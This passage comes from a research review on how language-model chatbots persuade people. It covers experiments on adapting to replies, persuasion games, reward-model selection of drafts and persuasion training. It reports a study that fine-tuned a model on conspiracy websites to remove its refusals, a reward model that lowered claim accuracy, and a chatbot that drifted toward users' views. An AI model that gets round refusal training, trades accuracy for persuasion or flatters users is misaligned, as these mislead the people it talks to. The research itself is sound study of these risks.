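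This finding complicates the idea that AI persuaders use replies as feedback. If Maya thinks the chatbot can't change its mind, she may not tell it that exemptions always mean forms. That leaves it fewer objections to learn from, yet it may persuade her more, because she hasn't rehearsed her reasons for disagreeing. People who raised fewer objections were easier to persuade, which is the opposite of what one would expect if answering objections were the main source of an AI's persuasiveness. However, an objection about morning exercise is probably easier to give up than one about a sick parent, and a few good objections might be all the feedback a persuader needs.

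Believing that they are talking to a machine doesn't always affect how much people change their minds. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that conversations had about the same effect on conspiracy beliefs whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. People may hesitate to argue with an expert just as they do with an AI, which would explain why this study didn't find the difference that Tomaino and Jung found between an AI and an ordinary participant.

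The same mechanism could have affected the comparison with expert humans. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI, but a 300-word answer that arrives within a second strongly suggests that it is. People rated the constrained AI 7.5 points more human-like than the unconstrained one. If they also argued with it more, some of the 4.2 points it lost may have come from stronger resistance. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less opportunity to evaluate the claims and argue against them. They add that attitudes formed with less scrutiny tend to fade sooner, but that the AI's effect did not fade faster than the humans'.

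### The number of claims or the choice of claims

The evidence on claim density is consistent with replies being important. Claims may persuade people because the model picks the ones that meet their objections. When the chatbot tells Maya that the hospital registers her number plate, that adds one checkable claim to the count, just as a claim about buses or air quality would. Objections also give a persuader a reason to bring in new facts, so a model that answers them well will tend to make more claims.

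In the 2026 data, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Hackenburg and colleagues list several possible reasons for this, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little, a larger number might be more likely to include the argument that suits the person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. They don't list the possibility that persuaders deliberately chose claims to meet objections, but counting claims can't rule that out either, because a count doesn't show what each claim was answering.

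One comparison in their study suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. When the analysis included the constrained AI, humans were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims, although the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Without the constrained AI, the estimate was 0.9 points in the AI's favour and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Any human advantage may have come from choosing better which claim a particular person needed to hear, or from relying more on reasoning, which a count of checkable facts would miss.

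The experiments that varied adaptation more directly give this objection less support. Models that listened first did worse than models that simply tried to persuade, models free to choose their strategy did worse than models told to use facts, and telling a model not to adapt made no detectable difference in Poland. Each test has a weakness, and choosing claims well could still add a point or two. But together the tests make it unlikely that choosing well matters more than having plenty of facts to choose from.

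Studying transcripts in which a model answers objections would not establish whether those answers change minds. Lin and colleagues considered coding "address objections" as a strategy but decided against it. A model can only address an objection if the person raises one, and people who raise many are probably already harder to persuade. Good answers could therefore appear to backfire only because stubborn people receive more of them.

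An experiment could avoid this by fixing the number of claims and varying whose objections they answer. After Maya complains about the forms, the software could let the chatbot make either two claims about registering number plates or two equally well-supported claims about another driver's complaint. If both versions moved people equally, the number of claims would be what matters. If the first version did better, the difference would measure the value of choosing claims to answer what the person has just said.

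## Whether models read and use the replies

A persuader can answer a reply, learn from it, or both. When Maya writes that exemptions always mean forms, the chatbot can answer her by explaining how the hospital registers her number plate. It can also learn something about her, perhaps that she is short of time, and open a later message by saying that lighter traffic will shorten the drive to the hospital. The chatbot needs only her latest message to answer her, but to learn from her replies it must form an estimate of her and act on it later, as the persuader in the formal account does.

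Ratings from before and after a conversation can't show whether a model used the person's replies. Some researchers have therefore studied when beliefs change during conversations, what questions the models generate and how their arguments change.

### When beliefs move

Moore and colleagues built a system, PersuasionTrace, that collects a rating after every message. They used GPT-5 as the persuader and instructed it to respond directly to the person's questions and concerns, build rapport and argue only for its assigned side. The instructions allowed it to lie and limited each message to 300 characters, enough for one or two points. According to the formal account, adapting should help most when messages are this short.

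GPT-5 probably did not see the ratings. The participants' instructions mentioned them, but GPT-5's did not. Without the ratings, it would have had to judge its progress from what people wrote, as an ordinary chatbot does.

The most detailed results on timing come from 84 people who discussed whether social media are making people stupid. GPT-5 argued against the claim with anyone who had rated it above 50 and for it with everyone else. Moore and colleagues used a clustering program to sort people into two groups by their sequences of ratings. On average, the 44 people in one group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side, while the other 40 ended about 44 points closer. This second group moved a long way early in the conversation, then drifted partly back and settled.

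Under the formal account, a persuader that learns from replies should achieve more with its later messages. But here the largest shift in opinion came when GPT-5 had little information about the person beyond which side they were on.

But early gains don't rule out learning, because other things could produce them:

- **Limited room to move.** Someone who drops from 80 to 40 after one message has only 40 points left to lose. People with higher starting ratings were indeed more likely to be in the group that moved. This can't be the whole explanation, though, since 54 of the 84 started at 65 or above and most of them could have fallen much further.
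- **The best argument first.** GPT-5 may have opened with its strongest point, which would make later messages weaker even if they suited the person better.
- **Fast learning.** If people name their main objection in their first reply, the persuader may have little left to discover.
- **Chance.** Someone who happens to give an unusually high first rating will tend to give a lower one next time, and GPT-5 was arguing for a lower rating with exactly those people.

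The drift back has several possible causes too. Writing replies gives people time to think of counterarguments. Sorting people by how far they moved also picks out some whose ratings jumped by chance, and such jumps don't last. The levelling off at the end may be partly due to the repeated questions, which Moore and colleagues warn can encourage people to keep their answers stable.

The two groups also may not be two kinds of people. K-means clustering returns as many groups as the researcher requests, and Moore and colleagues say the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Without a yoked control, it is also unknown whether GPT-5's messages would have produced the same curve in somebody else.

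Moore and colleagues also scored GPT-5's messages for their use of logic, emotion and credibility. The people who moved a lot had received more emotional appeals. In a separate group of 32 people, those whose conversations contained more claims to credibility moved less. But GPT-5 may have chosen its appeals in response to what people wrote. It might have claimed more authority because someone was resisting, for example, so these results don't show that emotional appeals work or that claims to credibility backfire.

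The text of a conversation gives some evidence about timing even without ratings. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a language model's internal activity. They had GPT-4o write about 200 conversations in which persuasion succeeded or failed, ran them through a small Llama model, and trained a probe to distinguish the successes from the failures. They then applied the probe turn by turn to other conversations.

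When one person asked another to donate to charity, the probe was best at distinguishing success from failure around the middle of the dialogue. When language models wrote both sides, it was best in the last one or two turns. During one failed appeal, the probe's estimated probability of success fell sharply when the person being asked wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again at "Have a nice day!", apparently because the probe did not distinguish politeness from agreement.

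So replies contain evidence about whether persuasion is working, and even a model with 3 billion parameters can detect it. But that Llama model was only reading the conversations, so its activity doesn't show what a persuader does with the evidence. The peak in the middle may just reflect when people answered the request for money, since the dialogues began with small talk and ended with goodbyes. GPT-4.1 also wrote extra examples of failed persuasion to balance the data, so the probe may have partly detected which dialogues GPT-4.1 wrote.

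### A game in which the persuader has to ask

Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's behaviour through their beliefs and desires. Language models often do well on written tests of this ability, but in those tests they predict what a character in a story will do. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a persuasion game called MindGames to test whether models can use theory of mind to change somebody's choice.

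The game has three proposals, A, B and C, on a topic such as regulating AI. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about their effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the persuadee to choose A. The persuadee knows only five, likes some effects and dislikes others, and starts out preferring C. Two of the four missing facts would make A look best, but the other two would make B look even better. The persuader can't lie, so it has to reveal the first two and withhold the others.

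In one version, the persuader can see what the persuadee knows and wants, while in the other it has to ask. The persuadee in the 2025 study was a bot that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information.

These rules take away the strategy that worked best in the political experiments, which was to give people as many facts as possible. A persuader that reveals everything loses. One that reveals $n$ facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

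$$P_{\text{win}} = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n \left[1 - 2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n + \left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of including both useful ones, given that the harmful ones are left out. The result peaks at only 7.5%, with six facts.

The 2025 study compared 124 people with several models, mainly o1-preview, an early reasoning model. When the persuader could see the bot's knowledge and values, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22% of theirs. When the persuader couldn't see them, people won 29% and o1-preview won about 18%, which was not reliably above the 10% that the researchers counted as chance.

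People also improved during the hidden games. None had persuaded the bot after one message, but 20% had by the third turn and 29% by the eighth. They were therefore using the bot's answers to work out what to reveal. The models did about as well with one message as with eight.

o1-preview's problems began in its opening message, where it revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people, and asked fewer questions. Once the bot had too much information, nothing the persuader wrote could move it back to A.

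In the original game, o1-preview won about 20% of the time. It won 60% with a worked example of a successful game in its prompt, and 80% when it had to choose at each turn between asking and revealing, though each variant had only 20 games. So o1-preview could use the answers, but usually didn't ask for them in the original game. Some changes to the game also made GPT-4o and two Llama models ask far more often, but they didn't win more games.

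### How o3 persuaded people without asking

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the game with o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, and then replaced the bot with people. In one experiment, these people played a role with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing what best suited those values. In another, they followed their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often the persuadee chose the persuader's proposal.

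| Persuadee | Knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People playing a role | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

(The human results against the bot come from the 2025 study.)

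In the hidden games against the bot, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions per game, but it also revealed 5.3 facts, about twice as many as human persuaders. It asked people almost no questions, averaging 0.4 per game with the role-players and 0.6 with those who followed their own values. It still persuaded about half of them, at least as many as the human persuaders did.

One reason is that people volunteer information. Maya mentioned the dialysis trips without the chatbot asking, and a role-player might ask which proposal is best for the environment, which reveals what they value. But if o3 had used such hints to pick the right facts, those facts would have persuaded the rational bot too. Moore and colleagues checked this by working out what the bot would have chosen after each role-play conversation. In the hidden games, o3 would have persuaded the bot 2% of the time instead of 51%.

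So o3 must have persuaded people in ways that don't work on the bot. For instance, when two proposals looked equally good, the bot always kept its original choice, while a person could go along with the persuader and be no worse off. The role-players' choices were almost never worse for their assigned values than the bot's would have been, so they weren't just being careless. A persuader can also change what people care about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems, which might sway someone who values safety but couldn't affect a bot with fixed values. Such arguments can work even if the persuader knows nothing about the person.

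However, the results suggest that o3 could have succeeded much more often by learning more about people's values. Among people with their own values, it succeeded 43% of the time when those values were hidden and 94% when it could see them. If careful questions could have uncovered the same information, asking them might have roughly doubled its success rate. Personalization had a much smaller effect in the UK study, but success in MindGames depends heavily on knowing what the other person wants.

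The difference is also uncertain because it rests on 23 games in which the values were hidden from o3 and 18 in which o3 could see them. The researchers excluded about half of all games in that experiment because the person's first choice didn't match their survey answers. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The smaller rise with role-players, from 51% to 66%, was not significant either.

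Current models may do better than o3, because the 2026 models that Ruan and colleagues tested learned about users over several turns. However, those models were not trying to persuade the users.

### Whether a reply changes how the model argues

If a model uses what people write, different replies should lead to different arguments. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) tested this using 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each conversation began with a question based on a Reddit post that was about marketing, politics or mental health, or that asked for a simple explanation of something. A language model played the user and replied in one of 15 ways, such as arguing, venting, correcting the chatbot or telling an anecdote. Another model labelled the persuasive techniques in the chatbot's messages.

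In the main analysis, the chatbots were not instructed to persuade, but they used at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 messages, most often an appeal to logic (69% of messages). The mix of techniques hardly changed across the 15 types of user reply, with a few exceptions. Compliments were 16 percentage points more common when users told anecdotes, evidence was 12 points more common when they asked factual questions, and encouragement was more common when they vented. The topic mattered more than the type of reply. Encouragement appeared in 53% of messages about mental health, compared with 20% overall.

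This is only weak evidence that persuaders ignore replies. A chatbot that isn't trying to persuade has no reason to change its technique when someone is unconvinced. The labels are also broad, so a chatbot can adapt the content of its argument while its technique stays the same. If it explains the hospital exemption to Maya and then the registration of her number plate, both messages count as appeals to logic, even though the second answers what she has just said.

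When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, the share of messages that appealed to logic rose to 77%. The share that encouraged the user to reflect fell by nearly 18 percentage points, to about 4%. Models that encourage less reflection probably also get less information about what the user thinks.

Wei and colleagues tested more directly whether information about a person affects what a model writes. Before their main experiment, they generated responses with and without heart-rate and pupil data, and with and without an instruction to use such data. Four judges then looked for signs that the model had adapted its responses to the speaker's emotions. They found such signs in 251 of 252 judgements when GPT-4 Turbo had both the data and the instruction, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the data. The data made almost no difference unless the model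 was also told to use it. Written replies are easier for a model to interpret than heart rates, but in Ruan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol also made better use of replies when told to.

The main experiment, with 24 people, compared conversations in which the chatbot had both the data and the instruction with conversations in which it had neither. People's ratings moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations when it had both and in 12 of 46 when it had neither. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had both, with about 68% of its messages containing a question mark, compared with 92% when it had neither.

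The model may have needed fewer questions because it could observe the person's reactions. But it was also instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone, and either that instruction or its more assertive style could explain the difference. A test that kept the instruction but sent the model another person's heart rate would show whether the person's own data helped.

Replies can also weaken a persuader's position. Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had 266 people either read a static statement about a controversial topic or debate the topic with a chatbot that took a position. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. Both sides moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Either side was most likely to shift when participants told personal stories.

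The chatbot clearly used the replies, but it used them to accommodate people. Developers train chatbots on human approval, which tends to reward agreement. An instruction to argue for only one side, like the one GPT-5 had in PersuasionTrace, should reduce this tendency but may not remove it. If GPT-5 softened its claims after people objected, that could be another reason some of those people drifted back.

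### Debating under formal rules

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a debating platform that requires each debater to answer what the opponent has said. It classifies every sentence as a move, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason or conceding, and tracks what each side has committed itself to. A debater whose opponent asks "why?" has to give a reason, make a supporting claim or withdraw the original claim. The debate ends when one side accepts the other's opening claim or gives up its own.

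Thirteen computer science students and nine AI systems, built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. More than 3,000 onlookers then compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. The AI systems took the top nine places in the onlookers' ranking. In the ranking by debates won, a student came first and students held five of the top ten places. (The count is six in the paper's text, but its table lists five.) The version of GPT-4o that onlookers found most persuasive came 13th in debates won.

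Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sound more persuasive than their arguments are. The ranking by wins may exaggerate this gap, because there was no independent referee and a debater lost by conceding or withdrawing. A model that readily agrees with people, like the chatbot in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, would lose debates even if its answers were good, while a stubborn student would do well. The study covered one topic and fairly old models, and neither ranking measures whether anyone changed their mind. But the onlookers' choices suggest that a message can seem persuasive even if it doesn't answer the opponent's last point well.

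### Answering a reply and learning about the person

These studies give good evidence that models respond to replies. Jiang and colleagues' chatbot changed its position because of them, and o1-preview could use the bot's answers once the rules made it ask questions. There is much weaker evidence that models build up an estimate of a person during persuasion and use it to choose later arguments. The most direct test is MindGames, where extra turns helped people but not the models. The models in that test often failed to learn about the person, but they were older models facing an unusually uncooperative persuadee, so the result doesn't show that today's models can't.

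Researchers could test whether current models learn from a person's replies with a simple software change that deletes all but the latest reply before the model writes each message. A chatbot that learns about the person would become less persuasive, while one that only answers each reply would be just as persuasive. None of these studies made this comparison, so they can't show how much either answering or learning adds to the persuasive effect.

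How much a chatbot could gain by learning about a person probably depends on how open that person is. Maya said outright what worried her, so a chatbot can answer her well without understanding her more deeply. It would need to learn more about someone who hides their real reason for opposing the charge.

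## What training for persuasion adds, and how it compares

In their 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested two ways of training AI models to persuade: imitating successful conversations and choosing replies with a reward model. Both used training data from the study's first experiment.

### Copying successful conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues trained two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, to imitate about 9,000 conversations, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. To choose the conversations, they dropped those of the six weakest models and predicted each remaining person's final attitude from their starting attitude, the issue and their background. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction.

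The models became only 0.26 points more persuasive, a difference that could easily be chance. The training did change how they wrote, because the share of their claims that were accurate rose by 4.9 percentage points. (Most of the examples probably came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than either Llama model.)

The weak point may be the choice of training examples, since a conversation can look successful just because the person was easy to persuade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better or worse arguing shifts people's ratings by a standard deviation of 3 points, and unrelated factors shift them by a standard deviation of 15. The top quarter of conversations would then beat the prediction by about 19 points on average, but only 0.7 of those points would come from better arguing, so that is all a model would gain by copying those conversations perfectly.

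### Choosing among drafts with a reward model

The other method used failures as well as successes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations. They cut each one into partial conversations (the first turn, the first two turns and so on) and trained the model to predict from each how far the person's attitude would have moved by the end. To keep the model from memorizing chance patterns in the data, they also trained it to predict the person's next reply, whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation.

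In the later experiments, the reward model chose among at least 12 drafts of each message, while the persuader's own weights stayed the same.

This made the two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive, about a third above their baseline of 7.3 points. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that the smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already trained extensively gained much less. The reward model added an average of 0.63 points across two experiments to these models' baseline of 9.8.

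A simple formula helps to explain the difference. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, choosing the draft with the best score from $k$ drafts gains, on average,

$$\text{gain per message} = r \times s \times m_k$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, $r$ is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores, and $m_k$ is how many standard deviations the best of $k$ random draws lies above the average. $m_k$ is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for the 20 used in the third experiment, so the eight extra drafts raise the gain by only 15%.

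The gain is small when $s$ is small, because the drafts then differ little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this explains the small gain for the developer-trained models, whose drafts may have been more alike. They also think a reward model could achieve more than theirs did. All the drafts in a conversation followed the same persuasion strategy, so if the prompt called for stories, their model could not choose a draft that used evidence instead.

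By the same formula, the reward model may be useful even if it is inaccurate. If the gain of 2.32 points came equally from seven messages, each contributed about 0.33 points, which makes $r \times s$ about 0.2. If drafts differ by 1 point, a correlation of 0.2 would be enough to produce that gain.

### Whether the reward model makes better use of replies

Training could produce a reward model that has learned only what works on most people, or one that also takes account of the person's reply. Suppose Maya has just complained about forms, and the 12 drafts include one about faster buses and one about registering her number plate. The first model might choose the draft about buses, while the second would choose the one about her number plate.

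The 2.32 points may include gains from adaptation as well as from training, because the reward model could use the person's replies when it scored each draft. The reward model was also trained to predict what people would write next, which should help it anticipate objections.

The number of claims explains little of the gain. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more fact-checkable claims per conversation, which would account for about 0.35 points at the study's estimate of 0.30 points per claim. The other 2 points must have come from something else, such as better-chosen facts, clearer explanations or a closer fit to the person. Adaptation would produce a closer fit, but we can't tell from the data how much that mattered.

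### Developer training and scale

The largest training gain that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came from OpenAI's post-training rather than their own. They compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be the same size and to differ only in that post-training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive across conversations with and without the reward model. Without the reward model, the gap was slightly smaller, with the newer version scoring about 11.8 points and the older one about 8.6.

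In a similar comparison in the study's supplement, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 72-billion-weight Qwen1.5 model simple training in ordinary conversation, and it moved people by 6.3 points. The version with its developer's own chat training moved them by 8.7. The researchers didn't design either kind of training to persuade, so a model can evidently become more persuasive as a by-product of becoming a better chatbot.

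It is unclear what the newer GPT-4o did better. It may have used replies more skilfully, or explained things more clearly to everyone. A comparison with Grok-3 suggests that the number of factual claims doesn't fully explain the newer GPT-4o's advantage. Excluding conversations with the information prompt, Grok-3 made about 10 more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have made Grok-3 3 points more persuasive, but the difference was only 0.5 points, which could be chance. The newer GPT-4o also scored 5 points higher than the older one on a 100-point scale of how much people felt they had learned, while Grok-3 did not score higher than the older GPT-4o.

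Scale had a smaller effect than the best developer training. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the computation used in a model's initial training on text. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.59 more points of persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the increase was 1.83 points. In one experiment, the smallest of those models, with half a billion weights, moved people by 1.2 points, and the largest, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7.

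Among developer-trained models, however, the estimated effect of scale was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Differences in training may have hidden the effect there, or it may shrink once models are good enough. The prediction that a model ten times larger than those of early 2025 would gain 1.59 points assumes that the overall trend continues.

Larger models might also be better at using replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that increasing model size helps more in conversation than in single messages, because an earlier study of single messages found diminishing returns. But this could also be because larger models know more facts and a conversation has more room for them. The study's own evidence is weak, since conversation helped GPT-4.5 only slightly more than it helped the smaller GPT-4o, well within the margin of error.

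### The cost in accuracy

The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims from the Llama models by 2.2 percentage points. The share was 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. The reward model's main task did not penalize false claims, because its score depended on how far people's attitudes moved.

More persuasive models can also be more accurate, though. Among models the researchers trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in scale improved persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by about 5 percentage points.

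The false claims also don't seem to have caused the gains. Across the study's conditions, persuasion did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims when the total number of claims was held constant. In the third experiment, each extra inaccurate claim was associated with about 0.3 points less persuasion. This correlation across models and prompts doesn't prove that false claims reduce persuasion, but it fits the idea that models make errors when they produce a lot of material quickly.

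Claims were least accurate when everything that increased persuasion was combined. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, prompt, training and personalization. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims each instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16%.

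### Training a model to write static texts

If training a model makes its static texts more persuasive, the gain does not come from adapting to the reader's replies. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested such training in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* with 835 Americans, who read texts on ten issues such as whether to keep the penny. One group read neutral texts, and the other four read texts that a model had tailored to their profiles.

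Dalmiere and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had modified to refuse far fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. Next they fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they used identity preference optimization to train it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, favouring the one that had changed its reader's opinion more. Separate groups read texts from the model after each of the three stages, and another group read texts by GPT-4.

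Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy-trained model. Preference optimization added only 0.03. GPT-4's texts did no better than the neutral ones.

The gain of 0.30 shows that training can help without feedback, but its size is hard to interpret. No group read texts by the original Llama model, so some of the gain may have come from reversing a loss of persuasiveness caused by training on the conspiracy websites. GPT-4's failure to persuade is also odd, because a single message from GPT-4o moved people by about 6 points in the UK study. This raises doubts about how well the experiment could detect persuasion.

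The result for preference optimization is uncertain too. With about 167 people per group, the margin of error on such a comparison is roughly ±0.2 standard deviations. Dalmiere and colleagues also chose the training settings by having another language model judge whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive. Each preference pair compared individual readers' ratings, which are noisy.

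In the UK study, fine-tuning failed and learning from measured attitude change worked, while this study found the opposite. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the UK models could already converse well, so fine-tuning by imitation had less room to improve them. The UK reward model also had far more data and could choose a new draft at every turn.

### Training against simulated persuadees

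Most developers don't have 56,283 measured conversations, so they have looked for data that is easier to collect. Dalmiere and colleagues describe a project in which Singh and colleagues used likes on Twitter. They collected 1.57 million pairs of similar tweets, each pair by the same author, in which one tweet had received many more likes than the other. They then used the pairs to train a model to make texts more persuasive. But likes measure popularity, and people mostly like what they already agree with.

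A simulated persuadee can at least take part in a conversation. In a study by He and colleagues, a large model, DeepSeek-V3.1, tried to persuade simulated persuadees, and small models were then fine-tuned on about 1,700 of its successes for each set-up. Training raised the success rate of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, from 51% to 95% with simulated persuadees when it used a method that spells out a calculation of what the persuadee stands to gain. With simple conversational instructions, similar training raised its success rate only from 55% to 58%.

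The model therefore seems to have learned mainly how to carry out a difficult method. The persuadees may also have been too easy to persuade. In a version where neither side received the payoffs in advance, the untrained model with simple instructions persuaded them 74% of the time. He and colleagues note that small models playing the persuadee tend to accept whatever they are told.

Reinforcement learning goes further than imitation because the persuader tries out its own messages, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Liu and colleagues trained their question-asking persuader this way. But a persuader trained against a simulation learns what works on the simulation, which is useful only if people react the same way.

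Moore and colleagues examined this problem with PersuasionTrace. They had GPT-5.4 read conversations and the belief ratings after each message, then score how human the persuadee seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0. An ordinary language model playing the persuadee scored 64.7, and giving it a map of related beliefs didn't help (64.2).

They also built a simulated persuadee that stores its beliefs outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, a network for the question of whether social media make people stupid might include a belief about attention spans. A language model splits each message into separate arguments and matches them to the beliefs they bear on. The program then updates the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that reflects them. This version scored 81.3. However, the scores all come from one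 language model, and a judge that rates a program as human as people may be missing the differences.

Another test used a naive persuader, which only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. The ordinary simulated persuadee moved 7.6 points more with this persuader than with GPT-5, while the Bayesian version moved 6.9 points less. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the ordinary persuadee's belief started at 3 out of 100, stayed there with GPT-5, and rose to 92 with the naive persuader.

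The choice of simulated persuadee also changed which persuader looked best. Moore and colleagues ranked five recent models and the naive persuader. The naive persuader came second when the persuadees were ordinary language models, first when those models had the map of beliefs, and last with the Bayesian version. A developer who used an ordinary language model for reinforcement learning could therefore end up with a persuader that repeats its conclusion. The training would not reward learning from replies, because nothing the persuadee wrote would affect what worked.

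Moore and colleagues assume, without testing it, that people would resist the naive persuader. That seems reasonable, but the Bayesian version resists partly by design, since a bare assertion gives it few arguments to process. Although the Bayesian version looked much more human than the language models, it was barely better at predicting the beliefs of 76 real people on one topic. Its average error was 14.3 points, compared with 14.5 for both language models.

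The UK reward model is in some ways a simulated persuadee too, because it predicts how a person will react to a message. But it learned from real people, and Hackenburg and colleagues then measured how much it helped persuade new people. Persuaders trained against language models also need to be tested on real people, which Moore and colleagues leave to future work.

### The levers side by side

The UK study measured most of these gains on the same 0–100 scale, soon after the conversation.

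| Change | Gain (points) | What the comparison isolates | What it leaves mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a static message | 2.94 (GPT-4o), 3.60 (GPT-4.5) | The whole difference between the formats | Adaptation, more text and facts, more time, social pull |
| Personalization | 0.43 | Having personal information from the start | How much of it the replies would have revealed anyway |
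| Information prompt instead of the basic prompt | 2.29 | The instruction to argue with facts | More claims, a different tone, lower accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on successful dialogues | 0.26, not significant | Imitating persuasive conversations | Better arguments and better answers to replies |
| Reward model | 2.32 (open models), 0.63 (developer-trained models) | Choosing among a model's own drafts | Drafts that suit most people and drafts that suit this person |
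| Developer training | 3.50 | Newer training on a model of about the same size | Everything OpenAI changed, including any better use of replies |
| Ten times the scale | 1.59 | The trend across models | Knowledge, fluency, use of replies and differences in training |

The first row shows that GPT-4o gained at most about 3 points from using replies, unless something else about the conversation made people less receptive. That limit applies only to GPT-4o as tested, and a better-trained model might gain more from the same replies.

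OpenAI's newer training added about as much as the whole advantage of conversation, so it probably added more than GPT-4o's use of replies did. The reward model added 2.32 points to the Llama models, which may also be more than adapting to replies contributes. It added only 0.63 points to developer-trained models, so adaptation could easily contribute more than the reward model there and still be well below its upper limit.

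The effects in these rows can't be added up, because the size of one can depend on another. The information prompt made the older GPT-4o about 1.9 points more persuasive than the other prompts did, and GPT-4.5 about 5.0 points more persuasive. An instruction to use facts evidently helps a model more if it can produce more of them. The effects of training and replies could depend on each other in the same way.

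### The missing experiment

To find out, researchers would need to vary both factors in one experiment. Some people would talk to an untrained persuader and others to a trained one, and within each group the persuader would see the person's replies in half of the conversations. This would give four average effects, which the table illustrates with invented numbers.

| | Replies hidden | Replies visible | Gain from replies |
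|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Trained | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Gain from training | 2 | 4 | |

In this example, training is worth 2 points when the persuader can't see the replies, so that much has nothing to do with feedback. It is worth 4 points when the persuader can see them. The extra 2 points are the interaction:

$$I = (E_{\text{trained, visible}} - E_{\text{trained, hidden}}) - (E_{\text{untrained, visible}} - E_{\text{untrained, hidden}})$$

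A positive interaction would mean that training teaches a model to use replies better. If the interaction were zero, the two gains would be separate and could be added together. It could also be negative if training taught a model to write such complete messages that it answered Maya's complaint about forms before she made it, so that her reply added little.

If the software hides people's replies from the persuader, they notice that the chatbot is ignoring them. The software could instead hide the replies only from the reward model. The persuader would still read what Maya wrote, so all 12 drafts would respond to her, but the reward model would choose among them based only on what works for most people. If the gain stayed at 2.32 points, it would not depend on giving the reward model her replies. Researchers would have to train this reward model on conversations with the replies removed.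 Otherwise, it would do badly just because its input was unfamiliar.

The UK study tested three of the four conditions in a rougher version of the crossed design, one that uses a static message in place of hidden replies. It tested a static message from GPT-4.5, an ordinary conversation with it, and a conversation in which a reward model chose its replies. It didn't test a static message that a reward model had picked from 20 drafts. Dalmiere and colleagues tested static texts at different stages of training, but had no conversations to compare them with.

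On the same assumptions as the earlier two-group calculation, the full experiment would need about 12,600 people in total to detect an interaction of 2 points, and about 50,000 to detect one of 1 point, which is still fewer than took part in the UK study. It needs more people than the two-group experiment because measuring an interaction takes twice as many people per group as measuring a simple difference of the same size, and there are four groups instead of two.

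## Effects on real choices and over weeks of use

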